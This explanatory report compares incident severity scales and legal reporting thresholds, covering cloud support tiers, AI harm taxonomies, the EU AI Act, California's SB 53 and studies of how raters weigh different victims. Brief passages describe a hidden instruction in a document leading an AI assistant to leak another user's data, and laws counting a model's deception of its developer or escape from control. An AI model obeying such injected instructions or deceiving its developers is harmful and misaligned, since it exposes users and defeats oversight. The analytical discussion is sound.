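Tiers can be defended on practical grounds as well as contractual ones. A customer who pays AWS $50,000 a month gets a reply within five minutes, which requires AWS to employ people who know that customer's systems. Without the fee, AWS might not employ them, so ending the plan wouldn't necessarily get free customers served any sooner. Many faults in a shared cloud service also affect everyone who uses it, so a repair made for a top-tier customer fixes the problem for free accounts too. Tiers therefore matter most when a fault affects only one customer.

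Other people may also depend on the customer. A hospital that keeps patient records in the cloud has good reason to buy a plan with fast support, and so does an ambulance service. If organisations like these mostly buy the expensive plans, an engineer can use the plan to judge quickly and roughly how many people a failure could hurt.

But a plan also reflects the customer's budget. A games studio can buy the five-minute reply, while a rural clinic may have to settle for a cheaper plan. Microsoft could answer that it doesn't recommend the Developer plan for systems that matter, since it describes even Standard as a choice for companies with "minimal business critical dependence" on Azure. That makes the clinic responsible, which is fair between the clinic and Microsoft, but the patients had no say in which plan the clinic bought.

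The definitions of the levels don't account for patients either. The top AWS level begins "Your business is at risk", and AWS uses the same words in its advice to public-sector customers. All three of Microsoft's levels refer to the "customer's business". Neither scale includes danger to people as a criterion. Adding one would take little work, since Ontario's scale does it with one line about public safety. The clinic's case could then get a higher grade because of the danger to patients, with no change to the paid response times.

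### Service tiers and status pages at AI companies

AI companies sell priority before anything has failed. When demand exceeds the available computing power, some requests must wait or return an error, and the service tier helps determine which ones. Mistral's *Priority Tier* puts eligible requests ahead of standard ones "during periods of high load". OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers large customers capacity that stays available at peak demand. The company's older Scale Tier guarantees 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

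Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes a Priority Tier with a 99.5% uptime target, which allows about 3.6 hours of downtime a month. Priority requests are handled before all others, while standard requests get "best-effort availability" with no uptime target. Anthropic no longer sells the tier, so only customers with existing commitments still benefit, and it doesn't cover several of the newest models.

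Tiers like these affect both who is harmed and how the harm is graded. In a shortage, people without priority get errors first. A company that grades the shortage by lost revenue may then rate it as minor, because the tiers protected the customers who pay most. Support also differs by tier. OpenAI lists 24-hour priority support for eligible ChatGPT Enterprise customers.

Status pages, where companies announce outages, separate customers less consistently. In June 2026 OpenAI posted an incident that affected only people on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *Disruption in service availabilty for Free and Go users* (2026) labels it "Degraded performance" and records a recovery about an hour after engineers identified the problem. An earlier OpenAI notice describes a "partial outage" for logged-out, free and Plus users and adds that the API, the service that businesses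 build on, was unaffected. OpenAI sometimes names the affected tiers in its notices, but its availability percentages pool all tiers, which dilutes an outage confined to free users. Nobody outside the company can use those percentages to check whether free users get a less reliable service.

Anthropic (2026) divides its status page by product. Claude for Government has its own line, as do the API and the versions of Claude on other companies' clouds. Free and paying users of the claude.ai website share one line.

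Two faults on that page began within about two hours of each other in mid-November 2026. One stopped people from buying or changing plans and lasted an hour and a half. The other broke Apple sign-in on the iPhone app, mainly for new accounts, and lasted 66 hours. The Apple fault may have lasted longer because it was harder to fix, or because it was less urgent, since people could still sign up with Google or email. The page includes no internal severity grades, so readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic put revenue first.

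### Scales made for harm from AI

Companies use the scales described so far to grade their own services. Three others were designed for AI. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* defines the first, which comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET staff used it to annotate 100 entries in the database. The second comes from the AI Incident Tracker at MIT, which uses a language model to grade the same database and publishes its categories in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced the third, a scale for security flaws in AI systems.

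| Scale | Bystanders | Children | Groups | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, early version | Count like anyone else | No separate rule | In a separate field that doesn't change the level | Type of harm, with rough numbers |
| MIT tracker | Count like anyone else | A category for sexual exploitation and abuse | A category for differential treatment | Degree of harm within each type |
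| Microsoft | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Type of attack, who is exposed and class of data |

The CSET scale runs from negligible to critical and refers to "humans", not users or customers. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures "a small number" of people and critical if it kills "many". The scale grades a near miss as if the harm had happened, so a self-driving car that almost kills a pedestrian gets the same level as one that does.

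Geography matters more for other kinds of harm. Damage to civil liberties is severe only if it causes significant disruption on "at least a regional or national scale". If police wrongly arrested one man because of a face-recognition error, the failure would probably rate moderate, even if he spent months in jail. Thousands of such arrests across a country could rate severe. The scale therefore gives much more weight to an individual's physical injury than to a violation of an individual's rights.

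AI Incident Database entries record uneven harm separately from severity. They list race as a basis in 23 incidents, sex in 13 and age in 5, but none of this affects the severity level. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Dutch tax authority's model that wrongly accused thousands of families, disproportionately immigrant ones, of childcare benefit fraud. On the early scale, the number of families and the national reach would affect the severity level, and the bias against immigrants would be recorded in the field for uneven harm. This separates how much harm occurred from how much weight it gets because of who was harmed, but it leaves out the possibility that discrimination is itself a further injury.

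Even the line about deaths seems to have been hard to apply. The annotators recorded loss of life in 8 of the 100 incidents, but rated only 6 severe and at most one critical. They must therefore have rated at least one fatal incident lower or marked it "unclear".

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presented CSET's later framework, which widened the list of possible victims to include companies, places and the natural environment. It left severity and the spread of harm to future versions, partly because some harms are hard to observe. In the paper's example, a child who sees a violent video on YouTube could be harmed even if the child doesn't cry and nobody else is in the room. A broken arm is much easier to verify. Any scale that depends on verified harm will tend to undercount psychological injuries, and children are less able than adults to report them.

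The MIT tracker began with ten categories based on CSET's work and now has 13, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Before that last category was added, a grader would have had to put sexual images of a child under a category such as toxic content or privacy. A case in which a chatbot encourages a child to starve still comes under physical or psychological harm, neither of which distinguishes by age.

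An earlier version of the MIT AI Incident Tracker described its levels as adding "quantifiable criteria" to CSET's scheme, so numbers can matter within a category. Because the model grades each incident separately, harm that builds up across many incidents, such as job losses, gets no grade. According to the AI Incident Database's 2025 description of the tool, the model received structured facts about the harm without the original reports' commentary, which had led to errors. Leaving out the commentary might also reduce the influence of sympathetic or hostile press coverage of a victim, though in spot checks at the time, the model's rating was one or two levels away from a human's for about a fifth of incidents.

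Microsoft's scale grades flaws that an attacker could exploit, not harm that has already happened, and it doesn't consider how many people a flaw exposes. If a hidden instruction in a document makes an AI assistant hand over "another user's data" without the user clicking anything, the flaw is rated critical. If the attack needs a click, the flaw is rated important, one level lower. The approach comes from ordinary security work, where the usual parties are an attacker, a user and a company with secrets. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote Microsoft's earlier AI guidance as a supplement to its list for traditional software bugs.

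People outside that trio are hard to place on Microsoft's scale. It rates tampering with a model's training as critical if the model makes decisions "that affect other users", and low if the decisions affect only the attacker. A benefits claimant whom the model screens is neither a user nor the attacker. Microsoft reserves the right to classify cases that the scale doesn't cover, and it would surely not rate this one low, but the written rule doesn't specify a rating. If an attack only changes what the model writes, for example by making it accuse a real person of an invented crime, the scale gives the flaw no level. Microsoft treats it as a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

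The scale also lets readers compare harm to people with harm to the company. Copying a confidential model by questioning it is rated critical. Reconstructing confidential records from the model's training data, which may be about people, is rated important, one level lower, and so is extracting another user's confidential input. Copying may rank higher for a technical reason, since a thief with a full copy of a model can attack it for as long as they like. But the order matters because Microsoft, in its companion scale for online services, commits to fixing critical and important flaws first. That commitment doesn't cover working out whether someone's confidential record was in the training data, which is rated moderate.

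### How closely staff follow the written scale

GitLab's support team once defined an emergency as a GitLab system that was unavailable or completely unusable. GitLab's *Document criteria for potential exceptions to our definition of emergency* acknowledges that "in practice we rarely downgrade emergencies", although many didn't meet the definition. This leniency helped only customers who had declared an emergency. Customers who relied on the written definition would have thought GitLab stricter than it was, and wouldn't have known to ask.

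Cases where an engineer departed from the scale by lowering a grade are harder to find, because engineers have little reason to record them. Staff may also give VIPs priority when their scale has no VIP line, and Illinois staff may not apply the one in theirs.

The published scales are also not a fair sample, because most companies publish none. Atlassian and PagerDuty sell incident-management software, so publishing a clear scale helps advertise their products, and the Illinois scale comes from a government rather than a company. These scales were also written mainly for outages, in which the person harmed is usually the customer. The most useful scales here would be the internal ones at companies whose AI products can hurt people who never signed up for them. Outsiders learned about Meta's ranking of countries and its special review for prominent accounts, for instance, largely from leaked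 documents.

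## Whose harm counts toward legal reporting thresholds

The laws that require incident reports are public, unlike most companies' severity scales, so anyone can check whose harm counts under them. These laws specify what companies must report, but reading them doesn't reveal how often companies comply.

This table compares eight sets of rules, five for AI and three for outages, as of December 2026.

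| Rules | Who must report | Which harms count | Whose harm counts | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Providers | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of rights | Any person, if the incident occurs in the EU | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Providers | The same, plus serious security breaches | Any person | AI Office |
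| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophes, and injuries from lost control or stolen models | Any person | State emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Much as in California | Any person | State financial regulator |
| US crash-reporting order | Named carmakers and operators | Crashes on US roads | Anyone, with a lower bar for people outside cars | Road-safety regulator and the public |
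| NIS2, cloud services | Cloud providers | Outages, breaches, injuries, the provider's own losses | Mainly users in the EU | National authorities, sometimes users |
| DORA, finance | Financial firms | Failures of critical services | Mainly clients | Supervisors, sometimes clients |
| Australia's outage standard | Telecoms companies | Loss of service | Customers, with lower thresholds in remote areas | Customers and the public |

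### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products or serves a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding who gets welfare benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains which incidents providers of these systems must report. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

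- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to meet the reporting threshold, and the victim need not be a user. One of the Commission's examples is a patient whose doctor makes a wrong diagnosis after an AI system misreads a scan. Harm to health includes psychological illness if it stops someone from carrying on with daily life.

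The draft leaves out incidents caused by users' "unexpected errors". If a nurse misuses a system in a way nobody could have foreseen, the patient's injury may not count, even though the patient had no control over the nurse or the system.

The draft sets a much higher threshold for breaches of rights. A breach is reportable only if it significantly interferes with people's rights "on a large scale", as when a hiring system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The Commission doesn't set a number, or say whether scale means the number of people affected or their share of a group. The 60 claimants in the earlier example, who wrongly lost their benefits, might be too few by either measure, since they were only 4% of the people screened.

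Sometimes a company must report a failure because of who was harmed. Power and water companies already report disruptions under other EU laws, so their reports under the AI Act cover only breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission gives the example of a system that rations electricity using a proxy for household income and so cuts off poor areas. If the system had spread the blackout evenly across a city, the company might have had to report it under another law, but not under the AI Act.

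Under the draft, property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, which is €500 for a €10,000 home and €25,000 for a €500,000 one. This relative test avoids most of the bias towards expensive property that a fixed sum creates. The draft also lists the effect on people's livelihoods as a factor, though according to a footnote, assessments of seriousness should generally consider monetary value too.

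Under the European Union's Article 73, a provider has up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. These deadlines don't rank harms by gravity. Infrastructure failures probably have the shortest deadline because they can still be spreading, so authorities need to hear of them sooner.

Some deaths never reach the AI Act's reporting system. Under Article 73, makers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because a separate law already covers deaths and injuries. The article doesn't apply to AI in cars and aircraft. The victims may be counted elsewhere, but Article 73 reports alone would give a badly distorted picture of whom AI harms.

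### The EU's duty for high-risk systems has not started

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include the ones that define such systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for incident reporting. It still lists the Commission's guidance as a draft, although Article 73 required the final guidance by August 2025.

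The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A benefits office that installs a screening model in 2026 could therefore use it for years before anyone has to report the case of a wrongly refused claimant, and claimants can't choose another benefits office in the meantime.

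The new regulation also changed who hears about some incidents. Normally a provider reports to the country where the incident occurred. But if a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The AI Office must then inform the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If such a system harms someone in Portugal and the provider's representative is in Ireland, the AI Office has to tell the Irish authority, but the provision doesn't mention the Portuguese one.

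Machinery has moved the other way, out of Article 73 and into its own safety law. The Commission must add matching requirements, including ones based on Article 73, to that law by August 2028. Until then, a factory worker injured by an AI-controlled machine has to rely on the existing machinery and workplace rules.

### General-purpose models

A separate duty already applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

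The Act gives little detail on how to report. Companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories agree to report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days. They also agree to report serious security breaches within 5 days, even if nobody was hurt.

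An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so Article 73 wouldn't cover a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with one. The Code's reporting duty could, because it includes deaths to which a model led "directly or indirectly". The Code also doesn't require breaches of rights to be large-scale. The Commission's stricter reading is in guidance that doesn't apply to general-purpose models, so it remains unclear whether a breach of one person's rights is enough.

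The Code also helps people who have no account with the company. Signatories agree to look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media, and to make it easier for third parties to report. They must also identify "the victim or affected group" in their own reports, as far as they know. If companies fill in that field carefully, the AI Office can compare how they respond to different victims.

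The reporting duty is limited mainly by how few companies it covers. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed the duty would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. A person harmed by a smaller company's model may suffer the same injury without anyone having to report it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, incident reporting applies to any frontier developer. Some of the law's other duties apply only to companies with $500 million in annual revenue, which is how CalMatters (2025), a news site, describes the law's targets.

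Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists types of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. They include death or bodily injury caused by a loss of control over a model, injuries that follow the theft of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A model's deception of its own developer also counts if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if no one is harmed.

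Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. Summaries often leave out the serious injuries, including the Assembly's analysis and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, which criticises the threshold as high. This matters because an attack that blinded 60 people and killed nobody would meet the legal test.

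The 50 victims can be of any nationality and needn't be users, but they count only if they were harmed in one of the ways the law lists, such as through expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that persuaded 51 people to harm themselves, in 51 separate conversations, would probably not qualify, because those would be separate incidents and bad advice isn't on the list. However, one injury caused by a model that had escaped its developer's control would be enough to require a report.

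SB 53 would not help the 60 benefits claimants either. As CalMatters points out, it doesn't apply to systems that governments use to score people in ways that can lead to them being denied services.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so a victim who isn't a customer can file a report, but only if they know that a frontier model was involved.

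New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law much closer to California's but gave developers only 72 hours to report. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* describes both laws as covering only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a few companies.

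### Crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists

Road safety provides the clearest case of a lower threshold for particular victims. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires carmakers and operators named in its order to report crashes that involve automated driving. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, the rules depend on how much of the driving the car does.

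For driverless vehicles, companies must report almost any crash that causes an injury or more than minor property damage. For cars with driver assistance, where a human has to keep watching the road, companies must report a crash only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, or the car hits a "vulnerable road user". That term covers pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users, motorcyclists and nearly everyone else who isn't inside a car or truck.

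If a car with driver assistance knocks over a cyclist and bruises their arm, the carmaker has to report the crash. If the crash instead gives a passenger in another car the same bruise, and no airbag goes off, the carmaker doesn't have to report it. This difference makes sense even if the two injuries matter equally, because NHTSA is looking for dangerous defects, and hitting a cyclist is stronger evidence of one than a minor collision between cars. The crash could easily have killed the cyclist, and the driver-assistance system may have failed to detect them at all.

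The order covers only crashes on public roads in the United States, and companies can report only the crashes they know about. NHTSA warns users of its data that some cars send crash information to the manufacturer automatically while others don't, so a company with better-connected cars may report more crashes even if its cars are no more dangerous.

### Outage laws that count customers

Laws on outages tend to use exact numbers. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires companies in important sectors to report significant cybersecurity incidents, and a 2024 regulation defines "significant" for cloud providers. An incident qualifies if, for example, a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if its availability is limited for more than an hour for more than 5% of its EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever number is smaller.

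People who use the service through an employer can count as users, but people who merely depend on it don't. When a hospital's cloud records slow down, for example, the count can include its doctors but not its patients. Other tests cover some of the harm this count misses. An incident is also significant if it causes a death or considerable damage to a person's health, or if the provider's direct loss exceeds €500,000 or 5% of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower.

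The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU. They have to report an incident only if it affects a critical service and, usually, meets at least two tests. One test is whether the incident affects more than 10% of a service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them, but meeting it isn't enough on its own. Others include how long the failure lasted, whether it reached two or more EU countries and whether it cost over €100,000.

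The fixed number protects clients of large institutions, and the percentage protects clients of small ones. At a bank with 20 million clients, a failure that affects 100,001 of them exceeds the fixed number but reaches only about 0.5% of clients. A credit union with 3,000 members could never reach 100,000, but a failure that affects 301 of them exceeds 10%.

A failure can affect everyone in a small community and still fall below both thresholds if the community is served by a large firm. If all 4,000 people on an island use a national bank with 3 million clients, an app failure that affects all of them reaches only 0.13% of the bank's clients. If the islanders had their own bank, a failure affecting 401 of them would exceed the percentage threshold, though the harm to each person would be the same. The percentage measures how severe the failure is for the firm's customer base as a whole,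 not for the community.

Australia's communications regulator addressed this problem directly in an outage standard written after a nationwide failure at the telecoms company Optus in November 2023. An outage is major if it affects at least 100,000 services, or all services in a state or territory, and the company expects it to last more than an hour. The regulator later added lower thresholds for local outages: 1,000 services for more than six hours in regional areas, and 250 services for more than three hours in remote areas.

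The threshold number for remote areas is 400 times lower than the national one, although the outage must last three times as long. The lower number is reasonable because it mostly reflects the greater harm of losing the same service there. Someone in Sydney who loses one network can often borrow a phone on another or walk to a shop, while someone on a remote cattle station may have no other way to call an ambulance.

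Even under this rule, a settlement with 200 services could lose all of them and not reach 250, unless its neighbours were cut off too. Adding a threshold based on a percentage of the local population would close this gap, but it would also lead to more reports about very small places.

None of the AI laws in the table has a lower threshold for small or remote populations. A legal test based on the share of all users harmed would miss the 12,000 people in the earlier example who got wrong advice in a minority language, unless it also looked at the share harmed in each language.

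### The same failure in different countries

Where the affected users are can determine whether a company must report a failure. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant as a cloud service, with 10 million users in the EU and 30 million elsewhere. A faulty update leaves 600,000 of them with a barely usable service for three hours. Under the NIS2 test, the company must report the failure if more than 500,000 of those affected are EU users, because the threshold is 5% of EU users or 1 million, whichever is smaller.

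| Where the 600,000 users are | Affected users in the EU | Share of EU users | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the EU | 600,000 | 6% | Yes |
| All outside the EU | 0 | 0% | No |
| 450,000 in the EU, 30,000 in each of five other countries | 450,000 | 4.5% | No |

In the third case, copying the European test elsewhere wouldn't help. If each of the other five countries had 6 million users and the same 5% rule, reporting would require more than 300,000 affected users in a country, and each would have only 30,000. All six regulators could then correctly conclude that the failure didn't have to be reported. A threshold of 500,000 users worldwide would make the failure reportable in all three cases.

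The company might still have to report if it paid out more than €500,000 in refunds, because the refunds could count as its own financial loss. The loss test doesn't depend on where the customers live, so harm to foreign customers could count indirectly.

If the fault kills one person in France and the service is a high-risk system, Article 73 will require a report to the French authority. If the victim is in Senegal, the duty is doubtful, because the provider reports to the EU countries "where that incident occurred". A lawyer could argue that the incident is the malfunction, not the death, and that it occurred on a server in Germany. The Commission's draft doesn't settle this. It provides only that the deployer's business location counts if the provider doesn't know the exact location.

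The answer may differ if the harm came from one of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the Code, the report goes to the AI Office, and the wording on deaths includes nothing about where the victim was. The link to Europe is that the model is on the EU market. In California, the victim's location wouldn't matter either, but a single death would count only if it came from something like a loss of control or a stolen model.

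Under the EU's AI Act, the deadline for reporting some breaches of EU law depends more on how many countries the victims live in than on how many victims there are. One way a breach can count as "widespread" is by harming the collective interests of people living in at least two EU countries other than the one where it originated and the company is based. Suppose a German company runs a hiring system from Germany that rejects women. If the system harms 10,000 women in France and nobody elsewhere, the breach isn't widespread under this test. If it harms 5,000 in France and 5,000 in Spain, it can be. The company would have to report a large-scale breach of rights in both cases, but it would have 15 days in the first and two in the second.

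### The reasons for these limits and the case against them

Regulators give three main reasons for drawing such lines, the first of which is workload. The European Commission wants its limit on rights cases to prevent a "flow of information on incidents that do not require any action". An authority with a small staff could easily miss a fatal defect among thousands of complaints about rude chatbots.

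Jurisdiction is another reason a reporting threshold may count only domestic harm. A French authority can order a product off the French market, but it can't inspect a hospital in Dakar or question its staff. It also answers to people in France, who pay for it.

Fixed thresholds also make reports easier to compare. If every bank uses the same numbers and the same form, a supervisor can tell whether one is having more trouble than the rest. Under a standard like "large scale", two honest companies can easily reach different answers about the same facts.

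These are good reasons to have thresholds, but they don't all support the ones in use. Workload justifies leaving out minor harms, but it doesn't explain why 60 people who lose their income should matter less than one who breaks a leg badly enough to need hospital treatment. Comparability favours a clear number, but that number could as easily be a share of the affected community as of the company's users.

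The argument from jurisdiction is weakest when the same product is sold both inside and outside the jurisdiction. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of reporting, and a death in Senegal can reveal a defect that will later kill someone in France. EU law on medical devices already partly recognises this. A manufacturer that takes safety action abroad, such as a recall, on a device it also sells in the EU generally has to tell European authorities.

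The broader criticism is that the definitions leave out too much. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, the EU's definition "excludes many harms that any common-sense reading would consider serious". The researchers also found no AI-specific reporting law outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. Most of the world's population therefore lives in places with no AI-specific reporting threshold.

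A law can reasonably start with a few grave harms and widen the list later, provided somebody is collecting evidence on what the list misses. Nobody has to report harms below the threshold, so evidence that the threshold is too high has to come from journalists, courts, researchers and victims.

### Who can read the reports

Most of these reports stay with the authorities. Under the AI Act, national authorities must report serious incidents to the Commission and tell the bodies that protect fundamental rights about breaches in their field. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework* notes that nothing requires anyone to combine or publish the reports. Article 73 also doesn't require the provider to tell the person who was harmed.

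California exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state can share them with legislators and the governor, though CalMatters notes that even those copies may be redacted. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on an online forum, describes the substitute, an annual report to the governor and legislature with anonymous, combined figures. The first is due in 2027. Secrecy has a purpose, since a detailed account of how someone misused a model could help the next attacker. But combined figures won't show whether companies responded differently to different victims unless the state breaks them down by type of victim.

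NHTSA is the most open. It publishes individual crash records online, including whether the car hit a pedestrian or a cyclist, though companies can ask it to withhold parts of the description as confidential business information. Outside researchers can therefore compare crashes by type of victim, which they can't do with the reports under the other AI laws in the table.

Under the outage laws, whether people are told about a failure depends largely on whether they are customers. Under DORA, a financial firm must tell its clients about a major incident that affects their financial interests. Under NIS2, companies must in some cases warn the people who receive their services. Australian telecoms companies must tell both their customers and the public. If a tenant's rent didn't arrive because her landlord's bank had failed, the bank would tell her only if she was also a customer.

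## How people and language models rate the same harm to different victims

Even with a precise law or severity scale, someone has to read the incident report and judge how bad the harm was. A researcher could test whether the victim's identity affects that judgement by writing several versions of one AI incident report that differ only in who was hurt, then asking raters for a severity level.

Searches of preprints posted since June 2024 found no experiment that tested this with AI incidents, though one may exist elsewhere. The available evidence is indirect because it doesn't include severity grades for AI failures. It comes from studies of how people rate harmful posts, whom people help, which lives language models favour and which patients the models would send for a scan.

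*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* has the most closely related material. It compares a language model's assessments of real AI incidents with the ratings people gave a shuffled sample of the same incidents. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three people rated injuries from self-driving vehicles and four rated chatbot incidents. This kind of comparison can show whether a model grades differently from people, but not whether either would grade a child's injury above an adult's, because each incident was presented only with its real victims.

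### Raters in eight countries

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each participant saw a random 33 of 66 kinds of harmful post. For each, they named a fine for the person who posted it and a sum Facebook should spend to remove it at once. They also chose one of five answers to describe how upsetting it was.

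The researchers used the average of the two money answers as their measure of severity. They first capped extreme values and put everyone's answers on the same range, since people differ in what they consider a large fine. In every country, severity then grew roughly exponentially from the mildest post to the worst:

severity = A × e^(kx)

Here x is the post's place in the country's ranking, from 1 (mildest) to 66 (worst). A sets the starting level, and k sets the rate of growth. Each step up the ranking increased the severity by about 2.9% in the United States (k = 0.029) and about 1.5% in India (k = 0.015).

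Most of this growth was not visible on the five-answer scale. By the money measure, American participants rated child exploitation imagery almost 15 times as severe as clickbait. On the five-answer scale, the averages were 4.68 and 2.48, a ratio of less than 2. Most incident scales also have about five levels, so harms that a rater considers very unequal can be only a level or two apart. A rater who thinks the victim makes a top-level incident even worse cannot record that.

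Rankings clearly differed by the rater's country, with correlations between pairs of countries ranging from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Egyptians ranked posting an adult's intimate images without consent as relatively severe, while Brazilians and Americans ranked it as relatively mild. If the same holds for sexual deepfakes, staff in California might grade a case in Cairo as less severe than the victim's neighbours would, even if the staff had no prejudice against her. The eight countries agreed most about the mildest and worst posts and least about those in between, so a reporting threshold in the middle of a scale may fall where raters disagree most.

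The survey provides less evidence about how the victim affects ratings. Posts involving vulnerable groups, such as children, had the worst median rank in six of the eight countries, but those posts also described different acts, so the victim's age is only one possible reason. Countries also disagreed about the sexualisation of minors, which ranked 45 places higher in one country than in another. The rankings are approximate because each kind of post received only about 100 ratings in each country.

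These perceptions affect what people want done. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, participants in a moderator-like role wanted harsher penalties for posts they found more hateful or offensive.

### One named person or a large group

Psychologists have long described an "identifiable victim effect", a tendency to give more help to a specific person with a name or a face than to anonymous victims with the same need. If it carried over to severity grades, graders might rate a failure that harmed one named person as more severe than one that harmed a thousand anonymous people.

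Identifying a victim now seems to increase help very little, if at all. Across 41 experiments published or completed by 2015, the average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05, or about a quarter of 1% of the variation in help. The effect appeared only when the experimenters identified a single victim rather than a group. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Maier and colleagues repeated a well-known 2007 experiment in 2024 and did not reproduce its result. They estimated the effect at zero, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3% of the variation. Another replication, in which 1,835 Americans read about sick children with or without names and photographs, also found no effect.

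"Compassion fade", in which people offer less help to a large group than to one person, has more support. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people offered less help as the victim group grew. However, the replication with the sick children found no difference between one child and eight.

Most of these experiments measured donations or willingness to donate. Someone can give five dollars to one child and still know that eight deaths are worse than one. The research therefore gives little reason to expect a report to receive a higher severity grade just because it names the victim.

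### Whether outsiders can judge the harm to claimants

In the earlier example of 60 people who wrongly lost their benefits, the ranking depended on giving each person a harm score of 3,000. At a real company, the person setting that score would probably never have claimed benefits.

In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) tested how well people who don't claim benefits understand those who do. They asked 987 Americans, a fifth of them claimants, whether a public servant or an AI program should decide benefit claims. The AI was one to six weeks faster, but it wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half of them answered for themselves, and the rest tried to answer as a member of the other group would.

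Claimants' answers were on average 5.9 points less favourable to the AI than non-claimants' answers. When non-claimants tried to answer as claimants would, their answers were 6.4 points too favourable to the AI, and so roughly the same as the answers they gave for themselves.

A larger test in the UK then included 1,462 people, about half of whom received Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. This time, participants earned a small bonus for each accurate prediction. The real gap between the groups was 5.7 points, but non-claimants' predictions about claimants were 4.2 points too high, so they allowed for only about a quarter of the gap. Claimants' predictions about non-claimants were off by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Non-claimants who knew a claimant or had claimed other benefits in the past were not clearly better at predicting.

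The errors are small. Six points out of 100 would be about a quarter of the gap between adjacent levels on a five-level severity scale. The questions were also about whether to use AI, not how badly a wrongful rejection hurts, and someone could misjudge the first but not the second.

Even so, the results are a reason to ask claimants before setting a harm score for lost benefits. A survey of the general public would be a poor substitute. Claimants made up only about a fifth of the American sample, so the overall average was within about 1 point of the non-claimants' average but nearly 5 points from the claimants'.

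### Exchange rates between lives

Language models now grade incidents too, as in MIT's incident tracker, and a researcher can question a model thousands of times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which outcome they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because the order can affect a model's answer.

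They then turned these choices into scores. In their method, a model's score for each outcome varies around an average, μ, with a spread, σ. The chance that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

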